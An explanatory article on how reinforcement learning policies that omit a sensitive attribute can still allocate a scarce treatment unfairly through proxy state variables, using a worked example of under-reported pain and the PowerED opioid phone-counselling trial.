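# How a reinforcement learning policy becomes unfair through state variables that carry a sensitive attribute

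## What the policy sees, what it maximises and what counts as unfair

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program uses records of situations, actions and results to learn a rule, called a policy, that aims to collect as much reward as possible over time by choosing the next action. Engineers have tried such policies on traffic lights, in finance and in medical care. When the decisions concern people, a policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly, even when its inputs do not include group membership. This can happen because other inputs, such as a pain score or a blood-oxygen reading, may depend on a person's ethnicity, sex or education. A policy that acts on such inputs can then treat people differently although their need is the same.

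Suppose a health service phones patients who use opioids for chronic pain. Each week, every patient gets either an automated call, which costs almost nothing, or a call from a human counsellor, but the service has too few counsellors. The PowerED trial, which prompted much of the research on this problem, worked roughly like this. The service wants to assign its counsellors to the patients they would help most, and it must choose them using the number each patient gave last week on a pain scale.

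### States, actions and rewards

That number is the *state*, S, which is the input the policy has when it chooses. The *action*, A, is one of the two calls. The *reward*, R, is a figure the service records afterwards, for example a higher one if the patient reports less risky use of the medication. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. "Counsellor if the score is 6 or more, otherwise the recording" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. *Need* is how much the patient would benefit from the counsellor. The policy has information about need only through the state, which measures it imperfectly.

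Rewards arrive week after week, so a policy needs a score that adds them up. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy, starting from state s, as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The sum in the brackets is the *discounted return*. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point of reward three weeks from now counts as 0.729 of a point today. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value. For a patient who reports a 7, it compares Q(7, counsellor) with Q(7, recording) and picks the action with the larger value.

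These definitions don't make the counsellor scarce. If the reward counts only the patient's health, and a counsellor's call always helps a little, the best policy gives every patient a call every week. Scarcity has to be added, either as a penalty subtracted from the reward or as a cap on the number of calls. Until it is, one patient's call takes nothing away from another patient.

The definitions also assume the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends on the current state and action and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, "not on how the state was reached". This is a strong assumption when the state is a single pain score.

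A hospital cannot let a program experiment freely on patients, so it will usually want an *offline* method, one that learns from a log of past decisions. A common choice is fitted Q iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Each log entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The method first runs an ordinary regression that predicts the reward from the state and the action, which gives a Q-function covering one week. It then changes the regression target to the original reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state, and runs the regression again, so that the estimate covers two weeks. After enough rounds, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Chi and colleagues point out two difficulties: the policy that produced the log may have behaved quite unlike the best one, and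 the log may hardly cover some combinations of state and action. For example, if staff rarely gave counsellor calls to patients with low scores, the log contains little evidence of what those calls would have achieved.

As Ernst and colleagues explain, the regression estimates an average outcome given its inputs, so it averages the outcomes of patients with the same recorded state and the same action. Suppose most patients who report a 4 have moderate pain, but a minority have severe pain and understate it. The estimate for a 4 is then an average over both groups, weighted by how many of each the log contains, and the policy gives both groups the same call.

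### Where the sensitive attribute enters

Two people with the same pain score of 5 can have different weeks afterwards. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) modelled such cases in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. One of their examples is diabetes, where the course of a patient's blood sugar depends heavily on age and gender. In their model, each person has a fixed *context*, and each context has its own decision process. These processes share the same states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities and rewards. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the context with the sensitive attribute, Z, a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex that should not by itself decide who gets treatment.

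Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write the model as three equations, one for each thing that happens in a week after the first:

$$S_t=f^{S}(Z,S_{t-1},A_{t-1},U^{S}_t),\qquad A_t=\pi_t(Z,S_t,U^{A}_t),\qquad R_t=f^{R}(Z,S_t,A_t,U^{R}_t).$$

The U terms are background factors that stand for everything Z and the recorded history leave out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in the pain example, S could be the pain a patient reports and U the pain the patient actually has.

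The equations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Z has an arrow to every week's state and reward. Each week's state has an arrow to that week's action, and both have arrows to that week's reward and the next week's state. Z has an arrow to the action only if the policy takes Z as an input.

A *fairness-unaware* policy is trained only to maximise reward, with no fairness requirement, whereas an *attribute-blind* policy is trained without Z among its inputs. The two terms are easy to confuse because the papers call the attribute-blind policy "Unaware". They call a policy that does have Z among its inputs "Full" (here, *attribute-using*). A standard attribute-blind policy is also fairness-unaware, because leaving out Z changes the inputs but not the objective. Enforcing fairness does not require leaving out Z. The method that Wang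 and colleagues propose for enforcing it needs Z to work out what each state would have been under another value of Z.

Blinding a policy to Z removes only one arrow from the graph, the one from Z to the action. The arrow from Z to the state describes patients and measurements, so no choice of inputs removes it. The arrow from the state to the action has to stay for the policy to respond to patients at all. The path Z → state → action therefore remains open. Over several weeks, the path gets longer. Z affects last week's score, the score affects last week's call, that call affects how the patient is doing now, and the patient's condition affects this week's call.

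The arrow from Z to the reward influences what the policy learns during training, because the Q-estimates depend on the rewards in the log. After training, an attribute-blind policy as described here acts on the state alone, so a person's Z can change the decision only by changing the state.

Lenders and employers call the same difficulty the problem of proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as neutral-looking features that can carry the same information as the protected attribute. Features can also reveal the attribute in combination, as a browsing history does in an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a set of features as a proxy if some function of them can estimate the sensitive feature.

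By that definition a pain score is a poor proxy, since nobody could tell a patient's ethnicity from a score of 4. But decisions can be unfair if the distribution of scores merely depends on Z, because a one-point shift can move a patient across a cut-off. Here, *proxy state variable* means any state variable whose distribution depends on Z. It may be easier to infer Z from a long record than from any one score. Hallak and colleagues ask whether a website could learn a visitor's age or gender from the pages visited, and they treat this as a goal. Their algorithm sorts past visitors into clusters, observes a new visitor for a while, assigns the visitor to a cluster and then applies that cluster's policy. They warn that a short record may not provide enough information.

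Leaving Z out can even create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model that predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges that group. A linear model that also uses ethnicity can subtract the group's preference for red cars and recover aggressiveness.

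Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who describe a software library for this kind of work in *PyCFRL*, say that unfairness results if the attribute influences the state variables and thereby leads the policy to withhold certain actions systematically. The attribute can influence the state variables without causing anyone to go without treatment. With a cut-off of 6, a patient who would score 8 in one group and 7 in another gets the counsellor either way, but a patient who would score 6 in one and 5 in the other gets the counsellor only with the 6. How much a reporting gap matters therefore depends on how many people score near the cut-off.

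### Three definitions of fairness

Write A = 1 for the counsellor's call and let z and z′ be two values of the sensitive attribute. *Demographic parity* requires that both groups get the counsellor equally often:

$$P(A=1\mid Z=z)=P(A=1\mid Z=z').$$

*Equal opportunity* requires this only among people who truly qualify, which in the running case means patients whom the counsellor would help (Y = 1):

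$$P(A=1\mid Z=z,\,Y=1)=P(A=1\mid Z=z',\,Y=1).$$

Demographic parity ignores need, so a difference in calls violates it even where one group is in more pain. Equal opportunity takes account of need and seems the natural standard for a scarce treatment, but applying it requires knowing Y. If the only evidence of need is the patients' own reports, the gap in the reports carries over into Y. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about arrest records. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a label built from arrests already contains the bias, and enforcing equal opportunity against that label will not remove it. Both standards also compare whole groups, so a service could satisfy demographic parity by phoning the members of the neglected group who need a call least.

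*Counterfactual fairness* concerns one person at a time. It requires that the person's chance of each action would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different, with their background factors held fixed. For a person with history $h_t$, and for every action a and every alternative value z′, Wang and colleagues write this as

$$P^{\pi_t}\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z'}(\bar U_t(h_t))=a\big)=P^{\pi_t}\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z}(\bar U_t(h_t))=a\big).$$

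The superscript Z ← z′ means "had Z been set to z′", and $\bar U_t(h_t)$ stands for the background factors the model infers from the history. In the running example, we take a patient who reported a 4 and infer the actual pain behind that score. We then work out what score a patient in that much pain would have reported in the other group, and check whether the policy would have chosen the same call.

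The comparison keeps the person's past actions as they were. Wang and colleagues argue that if these could change along with Z, whether a new policy counts as fair would depend on the policy that produced the log. As a result, the definition does not require a policy to make up for past actions. A patient who missed out on counsellor calls in the first six weeks is not entitled to extra calls in the seventh. Wang and colleagues also state a stricter version, in which the action must stay the same under every possible past sequence of actions, and note that it lowers the reward a policy can achieve.

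Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that Z does not influence, directly or through other variables. An attribute-blind policy would therefore be counterfactually fair if Z influenced none of its state variables. Whether Z influences a given state variable is an empirical question, and removing Z's column from the data does not settle it.

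The definition of counterfactual fairness does not include need. If belonging to a group changes only how people report their pain, the definition requires the same call for the same pain, which is what most people would want. But Z may also change the pain itself, for instance through worse working conditions. The definition still requires the same call in both versions of the person's life, even though the person is worse off in one of them. A violation is therefore evidence that Z influences decisions, but showing that this influence conflicts with need takes further evidence.

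### Counting the decisions that change

To measure how far a policy falls short, Wang and colleagues count. For N people over T weeks, they compare the action under one value of Z with the action under another and take the share of decisions that differ, using the pair of values for which that share is largest. If $a_{it}(z)$ is the call that person i would get in week t had Z been z, the formula is

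$$\max_{z,z'}\;\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,t)\text{ with }a_{it}(z)\neq a_{it}(z')}{NT}.$$

This *switch rate*, called the "CF metric" in the papers, runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (least fair). If 100 patients take part for 12 weeks and switching Z changes 120 of the 1,200 calls, the switch rate is 0.10.

A synthetic example that accompanies the PyCFRL library suggests that blindness may achieve little. Zhang and colleagues report a switch rate of 0.407 for the policy that uses the sensitive attribute Z and 0.446 for the one that doesn't. The estimated return also barely changed, from 8.606 to 8.588. This is one demonstration on invented data, so the small rise in the switch rate means little, but removing Z did not lower the rate.

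Outside a simulation, nobody observes the same patient under two values of Z, so the action under the second value has to come from a fitted causal model. Zhang and colleagues list as one limitation of their study that, on real data, the switch rate is only as accurate as the estimated counterfactuals.

The switch rate also doesn't show which group the policy favours. Suppose again that 120 of the 1,200 calls change when the model switches patients from one ethnic group to another. The rate is 0.10 whether all 120 change from a recording to a counsellor, all change the other way, or the changes split evenly. Only the first case would mean that the first group was losing counsellor calls. A policy that never gives anyone a counsellor scores a perfect 0, as does one that assigns calls at random. Wang and colleagues therefore report separately what percentage of treatments each group receives.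 These percentages still don't account for need, and losing a counsellor's call harms only patients whom the call would have helped.

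## A worked example: under-reported need and a scarce treatment

This example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A phone service has patients from two groups, A and B, with 20% in B. Each patient's need, N, is a whole number from 1 to 10, and in both groups a tenth of the patients have each value. A call from a counsellor helps a patient by N points and takes time that the service values at 5.5 points. The call is therefore worth N − 5.5, and the alternative, a recording, is worth 0. Ideally, counsellors would call everyone whose need is 6 or more, which is half of each group.

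Patients in A report their need exactly, so S = N. Patients in B report two points less, so S = N − 2, a reporting gap like the one Wang and colleagues describe for Hispanic patients' pain. The lowest score in B is therefore −1. No pain scale goes below 0, but allowing a negative score keeps the arithmetic simple. The log comes from a period when the service tossed a coin to decide who got a counsellor, and its reward is the true worth of each call. The policy is attribute-blind, with S as its only input. For now, a call this week doesn't affect next week, so the discount factor has no effect and fitted Q iteration reduces to one regression of reward on score and action.

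Among the patients who report any given score from 1 to 8, four in five belong to A and have a need of S. One in five belongs to B and has a need of S + 2. Their average need is

$$0.8\,S+0.2\,(S+2)=S+0.4,$$

and the regression therefore puts the worth of a call at S − 5.1. That is −0.1 at a score of 5 and 0.9 at a score of 6, so the policy phones everyone who scores 6 or more.

In group A, this reaches every patient with a need of 6 to 10, or 50% of the group. Patients in B report a 6 only when their need is 8, so only 30% of B get a call. B patients with needs of 6 and 7 report 4 and 5 and get the recording, while A patients with the same needs get a counsellor. These B patients make up 20% of their group and 40% of the B patients the service ought to phone.

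The blind policy earns an average of 1.21 points per patient, which is 97% of the 1.25 that perfect allocation would earn. Group B's average falls by 16%, from 1.25 to 1.05, but this barely changes the overall average because B is a small part of the total. More training data would not help, because no rule that uses only the score can earn more than 1.21.

Group B does worse when counsellor calls are scarcer. If the service drops the price and instead caps calls at 16% of patients a week, the policy ranks patients by estimated need. Patients who report a 10 or a 9 come first, and they fill the cap because each score accounts for 8% of all patients. All of them are in A, so nobody in B gets a call, not even the patients with a need of 10, who report an 8.

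### Changing one thing at a time

If the price is again 5.5 but the policy can use the group as an input, the regression can estimate a different need for the same score in each group. In B, a score of 4 corresponds to a need of 6, so a call is worth 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. B's cut-off falls to 4 while A's stays at 6, so half of each group gets a counsellor and the gap closes.

This remedy depends on the reward being right. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish *feature bias* (error in the inputs) from *label bias* (error in the outcome that a model learns to predict). They argue that if the outcome is accurate, feature bias is statistically easy to fix by including the group in the model or fitting one model per group. In their example, a Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests than a white defendant who sold drugs equally often, but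 a model that knows the defendant's race can learn to give those arrests less weight.

The algebra behind the remedy appears in Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. Their model is of a college with limited places that estimates applicants' skill from imperfect signals such as grades and test scores. With a single signal θ, and with the applicant's group g known, the best estimate is

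$$\tilde q=\frac{\mu\,\sigma^{-2}+(\theta-\mu_g)\,\sigma_g^{-2}}{\sigma^{-2}+\sigma_g^{-2}}.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of skill, and μ_g and σ_g² are the mean and variance of the signal's error in group g. The college subtracts μ_g, which in the phone service means adding two points to every B score. This removes a constant gap of any size.

The effect of unequal noise doesn't disappear, because a larger σ_g² keeps the estimate closer to the overall mean, whatever the signal. Suppose B patients no longer understate their need, but a random half of them report it correctly and the other half pick a number from 1 to 10 at random. A patient in B who reports a 10 then has an expected need of 7.75, less than the 8 of a patient in A who reports an 8. If the service can phone 24% of its patients, a policy that uses the attribute phones the A patients who report 8, 9 or 10, and nobody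 in B. Garg and colleagues prove a general version for college admissions with normally distributed skill. When a college admits fewer than half of its applicants, the group with the noisier signals gets less than its share of places, and its most skilled members have a lower chance of admission than equally skilled members of the other group.

Suppose the two-point gap returns and the reward also comes from the patients, so that the log records the value of a counsellor's call as S − 5.5. A call to a B patient with a need of 6 is really worth 0.5, but the log records −1.5. Letting the policy use group membership makes no difference, because the recorded value turns positive at a score of 6 in both groups. B's call rate stays at 30%. An audit that used the same records would find nothing wrong. Every patient with a *recorded* need of 6 or more gets a call, whichever group they are in, so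 the policy appears to satisfy equal opportunity. Among patients with a true need of 6 or more, 100% in A and 60% in B get a call. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) gives a more general warning that when one group's features are understated, decision cut-offs that satisfy standard group-fairness constraints will in general differ from those that accurate data would give.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but errors in a self-reported reward don't always distort the policy. The policy depends on the difference between the reward after a counsellor's call and the reward after a recording. If B patients understated how well they were doing by two points after either call, the errors would cancel within the group. The harm in the example arises because the logged reward is too low after a counsellor's call but correct, at 0,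 after a recording.

If only the reward is mismeasured, hiding the group from the policy can even help. Suppose B patients report their scores accurately, but the log understates the worth of their counsellor calls by two points. An attribute-using policy learns that calls to B patients achieve little and raises their cut-off to 8. A blind policy averages the error over both groups, estimates the worth of a call as S − 5.9, and phones everyone with a need of 6 or more, which happens to be the correct cut-off.

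In simulations from the "Bias on Demand" chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues also found that the effect of hiding the group from a model depends on where the error lies. They generated synthetic data with known biases and trained models with and without the group as an input. In a college-admission case with a biased input, hiding the group created bias that the model trained with it didn't have. In a lending case with a mismeasured outcome, hiding the group reduced the differences between groups. It had no effect where the remaining inputs already encoded the group. Advice to include or exclude the sensitive attribute is therefore of little use until someone has established which variable is wrong.

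Group size also affects who gets a call. With the blind policy and the true reward, if B makes up 80% of the patients, average need at a given score is S + 1.6 and a call is worth S − 3.9, which is positive from a score of 4. B patients then get every call worth making, but the policy also phones A patients with needs of 4 and 5, for whom the counsellor's time is worth more than the help. If B's share of the patients is p, average need is S + 2p, so the cut-off is 6 when p is below a quarter, 5 when it is between a quarter and three quarters, and 4 above that. With equal groups, the policy does not phone B patients with a need of 6, though it should, and phones A patients with a need of 5, though it should not.

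So a blind policy interprets a score according to what it means for most of the people who report it, and a group that under-reports is harmed mainly when it is a minority. In the general formula that Garg and colleagues derive for a college that can't use group membership, each group's weight is its share of applicants multiplied by how often its members produce that particular signal. In the phone service, both groups produce the scores from 1 to 8 equally often, so for those scores the weights depend only on group size. Only members of A report a 9 or 10, and only members of B report a 0 or −1, so those scores reveal the patient's group.

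Now suppose B is again 20% of the patients and everyone reports accurately, but B's need really runs from −1 to 8. (A need of −1 means that a counsellor's call would leave the patient slightly worse off.) The blind policy phones patients who score 6 or more, so 50% of A and 30% of B again get a counsellor. This time the allocation is correct, because every patient who gets the recording would benefit less from a counsellor's call than the patients who get one.

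| Case | Cut-off in A / B | Calls in A | Calls in B | Worthwhile calls refused | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap, blind policy | 6 / 6 | 50% | 30% | B, needs 6 and 7 | 0.20 |
| Policy uses the group, true reward | 6 / 4 | 50% | 50% | None | 0 |
| Policy uses the group, self-reported reward | 6 / 6 | 50% | 30% | B, needs 6 and 7 | 0.20 |
| B is 80% of patients, blind policy | 4 / 4 | 70% | 50% | None | 0.20 |
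| Real difference in need, blind policy | 6 / 6 | 50% | 30% | None | 0.20 |

The switch rate doesn't show whether a policy withholds worthwhile calls, but the last column does. In the original case, a patient with a need of 7 reports a 7 as a member of A and gets a counsellor, but reports a 5 as a member of B and gets the recording. The same happens at a need of 6, so switching the group changes 20% of the decisions. The rate is also 20% if membership of B really lowers need by two points. It is the same in four of the five cases, but the policy withholds worthwhile calls in only two. The only policy with a perfect switch rate uses the group explicitly and learned from the true reward. Counterfactual preprocessing would close the gap in the original case, but where need really differs it would also result in calls to B patients with needs of 4 and 5, for whom a call isn't worthwhile.

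### Three routes from the attribute to the action

Under a reporting gap, the sensitive attribute changes the score but not the need. Where need really differs between groups, the attribute changes need, which in turn changes the score. The attribute can also affect the action by inference, even when every measurement is exact, because the state predicts the group and the group predicts how well the treatment works.

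A simulation by Wang and colleagues works this way, although they didn't design it to make the point. In it, the immediate gain from treatment is

$$0.5+0.7\,S-\delta Z,$$

where Z is 0 or 1 and δ sets how strongly the attribute matters. S is the true state, so nobody under-reports anything. With δ = 1, treatment helps people with Z = 0 whenever S is above −0.71, but it helps people with Z = 1 only when S is above 0.71. In the first week S averages −0.3 where Z = 0 and 0.7 where Z = 1, so a high S is a sign that Z is probably 1.

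Without Z, a policy that maximises only the first week's reward weights the two groups' gains by the probability of each group at each value of S. This gives a single cut-off near −0.11. People with Z = 0 and a state between −0.71 and −0.11 go without a treatment that would help them. People with Z = 1 and a state between −0.11 and 0.71 get a treatment that lowers their reward. Measuring S more carefully wouldn't prevent these errors, because S is already exact.

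This calculation assumes that treatment in the log didn't depend on the group. In the log that Wang and colleagues simulated, about 20% of the people with Z = 0 got treatment, compared with about 80% of those with Z = 1. In a log like this, a regression without Z will also count some of the difference between the groups as an effect of the treatment.

The three routes call for different responses. A reporting gap is a measurement problem, and the people it harms have a claim to the same treatment as others with the same need. Inference raises the harder question of whether a decision about one person should rely on averages for that person's group. If need really differs, the policy's response to the score may be what a clinician would want, although the cause of the difference may still be an injustice that somebody should address.

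### Why reported scores cannot settle which route it is

In the original case, B patients have needs from 1 to 10 and subtract two. In the last case, they have needs from −1 to 8 and subtract nothing. Both cases produce the same scores in the same proportions, so an analyst who sees only groups and scores can't tell them apart, even though B should get more calls only in the original case.

City governments have the same difficulty with residents' complaints. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) study reports of problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few fallen trees, or it may have many that nobody reports. They prove that these cases can't be told apart if the data contain only the first report of each problem. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) likewise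 notes that the rates at which groups make true and false reports of harm can't be estimated directly from the reports.

Following people for longer does not necessarily expose the gap. In *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, Mielke and Christiansen (2023) prove, for a standard model of an epidemic, that a constant rate of under-reporting need not leave a trace in the curve of cases over time, even though infections spread non-linearly. Finding the true number of infections takes a separate measurement, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample of the population. The phone service has the same problem if B patients leave out the same two points every week.

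Evidence that doesn't depend on the patients' scores can distinguish the two cases, and accurate outcomes are the most useful kind. A call to a B patient who scores 4 is worth 0.5 under the reporting gap but −1.5 if need really differs. One can also compare the groups at the cut-off score of 6, where a call is worth 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B under the reporting gap, but 0.5 in both if need really differs. The policy already phones these patients, so this comparison doesn't require an experiment on patients with low scores. It does require an outcome that the patients' reporting habits haven't distorted.

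Liu and colleagues found another kind of evidence in duplicate reports. The first report establishes that the tree is down. The number of further reports before the city inspects it shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report things. If a neighbourhood's known problems wait a combined 100 days for inspection and draw 30 further reports in that time, the estimated rate is 0.3 a day, and the average delay between the event and the first report is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 days. With 10 further reports over the same 100 days, the delay is 10 days. The method works because different people can notice and report the same tree. It doesn't carry over to pain scores, since a second score comes from the same patient and is too low by the same two points.

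An analyst could also know from another source how the measurement goes wrong. In *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Liu and Ghassami (2026) study treatment rules for a hidden condition, such as the true severity of a disease, when the record contains only an error-prone category. In their setting, the hidden condition also influenced who got treatment in the past, unlike in the phone service, where a coin toss decided. They prove that the data then don't determine the benefit of treatment at a given recorded category. Under some further assumptions, an analyst can compute that benefit if they know the probability of each recorded category given each true one. Without those probabilities, one of their methods computes an upper and a lower bound on the benefit. If zero lies between the bounds, the analyst can't tell from the data whether treatment helps.

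These methods assume that the hidden condition is the only thing about the patient that affects the record. A reporting gap violates that assumption, because two patients with the same condition get different records if they belong to different groups. An analyst would have to describe the measurement process separately for each group and support each description with outside evidence.

### What waiting does to the gap

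So far each patient has had one decision. Now the decision is repeated every week, with the cut-off still at a score of 6, and need rises by one point in every week without a counsellor's call. An A patient with a need of 6 gets a call at once. A B patient with the same need reports a 4 in the first week, a 5 in the second week, when the need is 7, and a 6 in the third week, when the need is 8. The B patient therefore gets the call two weeks later than the A patient, and is in worse condition by then.

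The delay equals the reporting gap divided by the weekly rise in need. If need rises by half a point a week, the delay is four weeks. Retraining the policy on data from several weeks might lower the cut-off, because an early call would prevent later deterioration. But as long as both groups share one cut-off, B patients' actual need will be two points higher than A patients' when they reach it.

Liu and colleagues measured delays of this kind in 223,416 requests about street trees in New York City. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens, after adjustment for the type of problem. Higher incomes, more college degrees and a larger white population were all associated with faster reporting. If the city handles problems in the order they are reported, reporting a problem late also delays its repair. The study shows the reporting gap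 directly, but the harm from a delay depends on how the tree's condition changes before the repair.

A delay corrects itself if need keeps rising, the score rises with it, and the treatment still works when it arrives. Each of these can fail:

- If need stays at 6, the B patient reports a 4 every week and never gets a counsellor.
- In a twelve-week programme, a patient whose need rises by a tenth of a point a week would have to wait twenty weeks, so the programme ends first.
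- If B patients never report more than a 5, however bad things get, a rise in need can't help them.
- An overdose in the second week makes a call in the third week useless.
- If the service has a cap on calls instead of a price, the cut-off may rise as everyone's need rises, and the B patient may stay just below it.

A policy with memory can also correct the gap by learning from how a patient responds. Suppose the service phones a patient who reports a 4, and the log accurately records that the call was worth 0.5. Only a need of 6 fits that result. From then on, the policy can treat the patient's need as 6, whatever score they report and without knowing their group. A policy that uses only this week's score can't do this. Wang and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually fair policy needs only the current week's counterfactual states if the rules governing patients don't change over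 time. But computing those states requires the sensitive attribute, and the theorem gives no such guarantee for a policy that is blind to it.

The first call to a patient, however, is expected to lose reward. The example assumes that need stays constant and that a single call reveals it. Of the patients who report a 5, four in five have a need of 5 and one in five has a need of 7, so a trial call loses 0.1 points on average. The service can then keep calling the B patients, which earns 0.3 points a week per patient tried, so the gain exceeds the initial loss within a week.

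At a score of 4, the first call loses 1.1 points and each later call gains 0.1. In a twelve-week programme, the remaining eleven weeks add exactly 1.1, so the service breaks even. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains never total more than 0.9, however long the programme lasts. Perfect memory makes it possible to correct for under-reporting, but a policy that has it and maximises discounted reward would still identify only the B patients with a need of 7 and leave those with a need of 6 untreated.

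The problem is worse if the policy learns only from its own past decisions. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a service that stops phoning patients with scores of 4 and 5 stops collecting the evidence that some of them need calls. Lee, Padh and colleagues suggest taking more chances on people for whom the model's predictions are less certain. In their simulations, a simple version of this approach improved measures of fairness without lowering the lender's returns.

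That result may not carry over to a reporting gap. Lee and colleagues focus on groups for which the model is uncertain because it has seen too few of their members, so every new case helps. The phone service could have data on a million patients with a score of 4 and still be right that calling one of them loses 1.1 points on average. Exploration helps here only if the policy remembers each patient's response or can use the patient's group. Lee and colleagues also warn that random decisions about loans or jobs may be unlawful, and they cite an experiment in which randomised strategies overtook a fixed rule only at the fiftieth step, whereas a patient in a twelve-week programme gets twelve decisions.

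### When the policy withholds treatment

In the example, B patients go without calls they need because several conditions hold at once. If any one of them did not hold, the loss would shrink or disappear.

- **The recorded state differs between groups at equal need.** A difference in average scores doesn't establish this, since it can just as well come from a difference in need.
- **The action depends on the state, in the direction that hurts the group.** If the service sent counsellors to patients with *low* scores, for instance because they are the likeliest to drop out, under-reporting would bring B more calls.
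- **The action is costly or scarce.** Without a price or a cap, everybody would get a counsellor.
- **Enough patients lie near the threshold.** Those at risk have a need that reaches the cut-off, but by less than the reporting gap. If every B patient had a need of either 3 or 9, the two missing points would change no decision.
- **Neither the reward, the other inputs nor the history lets the policy correct the gap.** An accurate reward does so if the policy can also use the group. A second measure of need does so if B patients don't understate that one too, and a record of past responses does so if the service has phoned the patient before.

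## Opioid counselling by phone: the PowerED trial

The phone service in the worked example is a simplified version of PowerED, a trial of a twelve-week phone programme for people at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. Each week, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether a patient would hear a recording or talk to a counsellor. The algorithm was attribute-blind with respect to ethnicity, sex and education. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both present the trial as the reason for their work on fairness, and both trained new policies on its data. They are concerned that an algorithm like this may give Hispanic patients fewer calls with a counsellor because these patients report less pain.

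### How the trial assigned its counsellors

*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) covers the 228 patients assigned to PowerED in a randomised trial that compared it with an enhanced form of usual care. The researchers recruited adults who had come to one of two emergency departments in southeast Michigan mainly because of pain and who reported some misuse of opioid painkillers in the previous three months. They excluded people who could not communicate in English and people with a moderate or severe opioid use disorder.

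These patients got a short automated call on up to five days a week and used the keypad to answer questions about their pain and opioid use in the previous 24 hours. Once a week, the algorithm also chose one of three sessions for each patient:

- a recorded call of under 5 minutes, with messages about safe opioid use and coping with pain
- a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes, which also asked about the patient's beliefs and gave information on matters such as preventing an overdose
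- a live call of 20 minutes, in which a counsellor discussed the patient's risks and symptoms and helped to set goals

The state included the session number and the patient's misuse score, pain severity and number of substances used at the start of the programme. It also included recent answers about pain and *pain interference*, which is how much pain gets in the way of daily life. If a patient answered no automated calls in a week, the algorithm used their answers from the most recent week in which they had answered. Patients answered only about half of the calls, and in 27% of patient-weeks they answered none.

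The algorithm's objective was to lower a weekly risk score, which runs from 1 (best) to 7. Patients who took no opioid pills that week scored 1. The others answered three questions: how often they had needed more medication than prescribed, how often they had taken somebody else's, and how often they had used it for other symptoms, such as anxiety or poor sleep. "Several times" counted as 1, "once or twice" as 2 and "not at all" as 3. With each answer q averaged over the week, the score was

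$$\text{risk}=7-\big[(q_{\text{need}}-1)+(q_{\text{friend}}-1)+(q_{\text{symptoms}}-1)\big].$$

A patient who answered "once or twice" every time would score 4.

PowerED used LinUCB, which is a *contextual bandit* algorithm. Such an algorithm learns how well each action works in each situation, but it doesn't plan for the effect of this week's action on later weeks. In its standard form, LinUCB runs a separate linear regression for each action a and chooses the action with the highest value of

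$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}M_a^{-1}x}.$$

Here x is the list of state variables, and the first term is the predicted reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. The matrix M_a summarises the states in which the algorithm has already tried the action, so the bonus is large for patients who are unlike those who received that type of call before. The bonus makes the algorithm experiment, but it depends on the patient only through x, so a patient who understates their pain, and therefore looks like many earlier patients, prompts no extra experiments.

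The worked example penalised the use of the counsellor's time, whereas PowerED used a tie-break. The algorithm chose a recording over a live call if it predicted the same risk after either.

Over the whole trial, the algorithm chose the short recording in 42% of decisions, the longer one in 35% and the live call in 22%. The share of live calls fell as the algorithm gathered data, from 33.5% in the first five weeks to 16.4% after week 125. Patients completed 59% of their assigned live calls, so only about 13% of decisions led to a conversation with a counsellor.

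Over the same period, the estimated weekly score for reported risk fell from 2.3 at the beginning of the trial to 1.3 after 120 weeks among patients who had the highest misuse scores when they started their programme. Piette and colleagues adjusted for how far each patient had got in the programme, and they interpret the trend as a sign that the algorithm's choices improved. But the analysis compares earlier with later patients in the same group, so the pandemic or changes in who enrolled could also have contributed.

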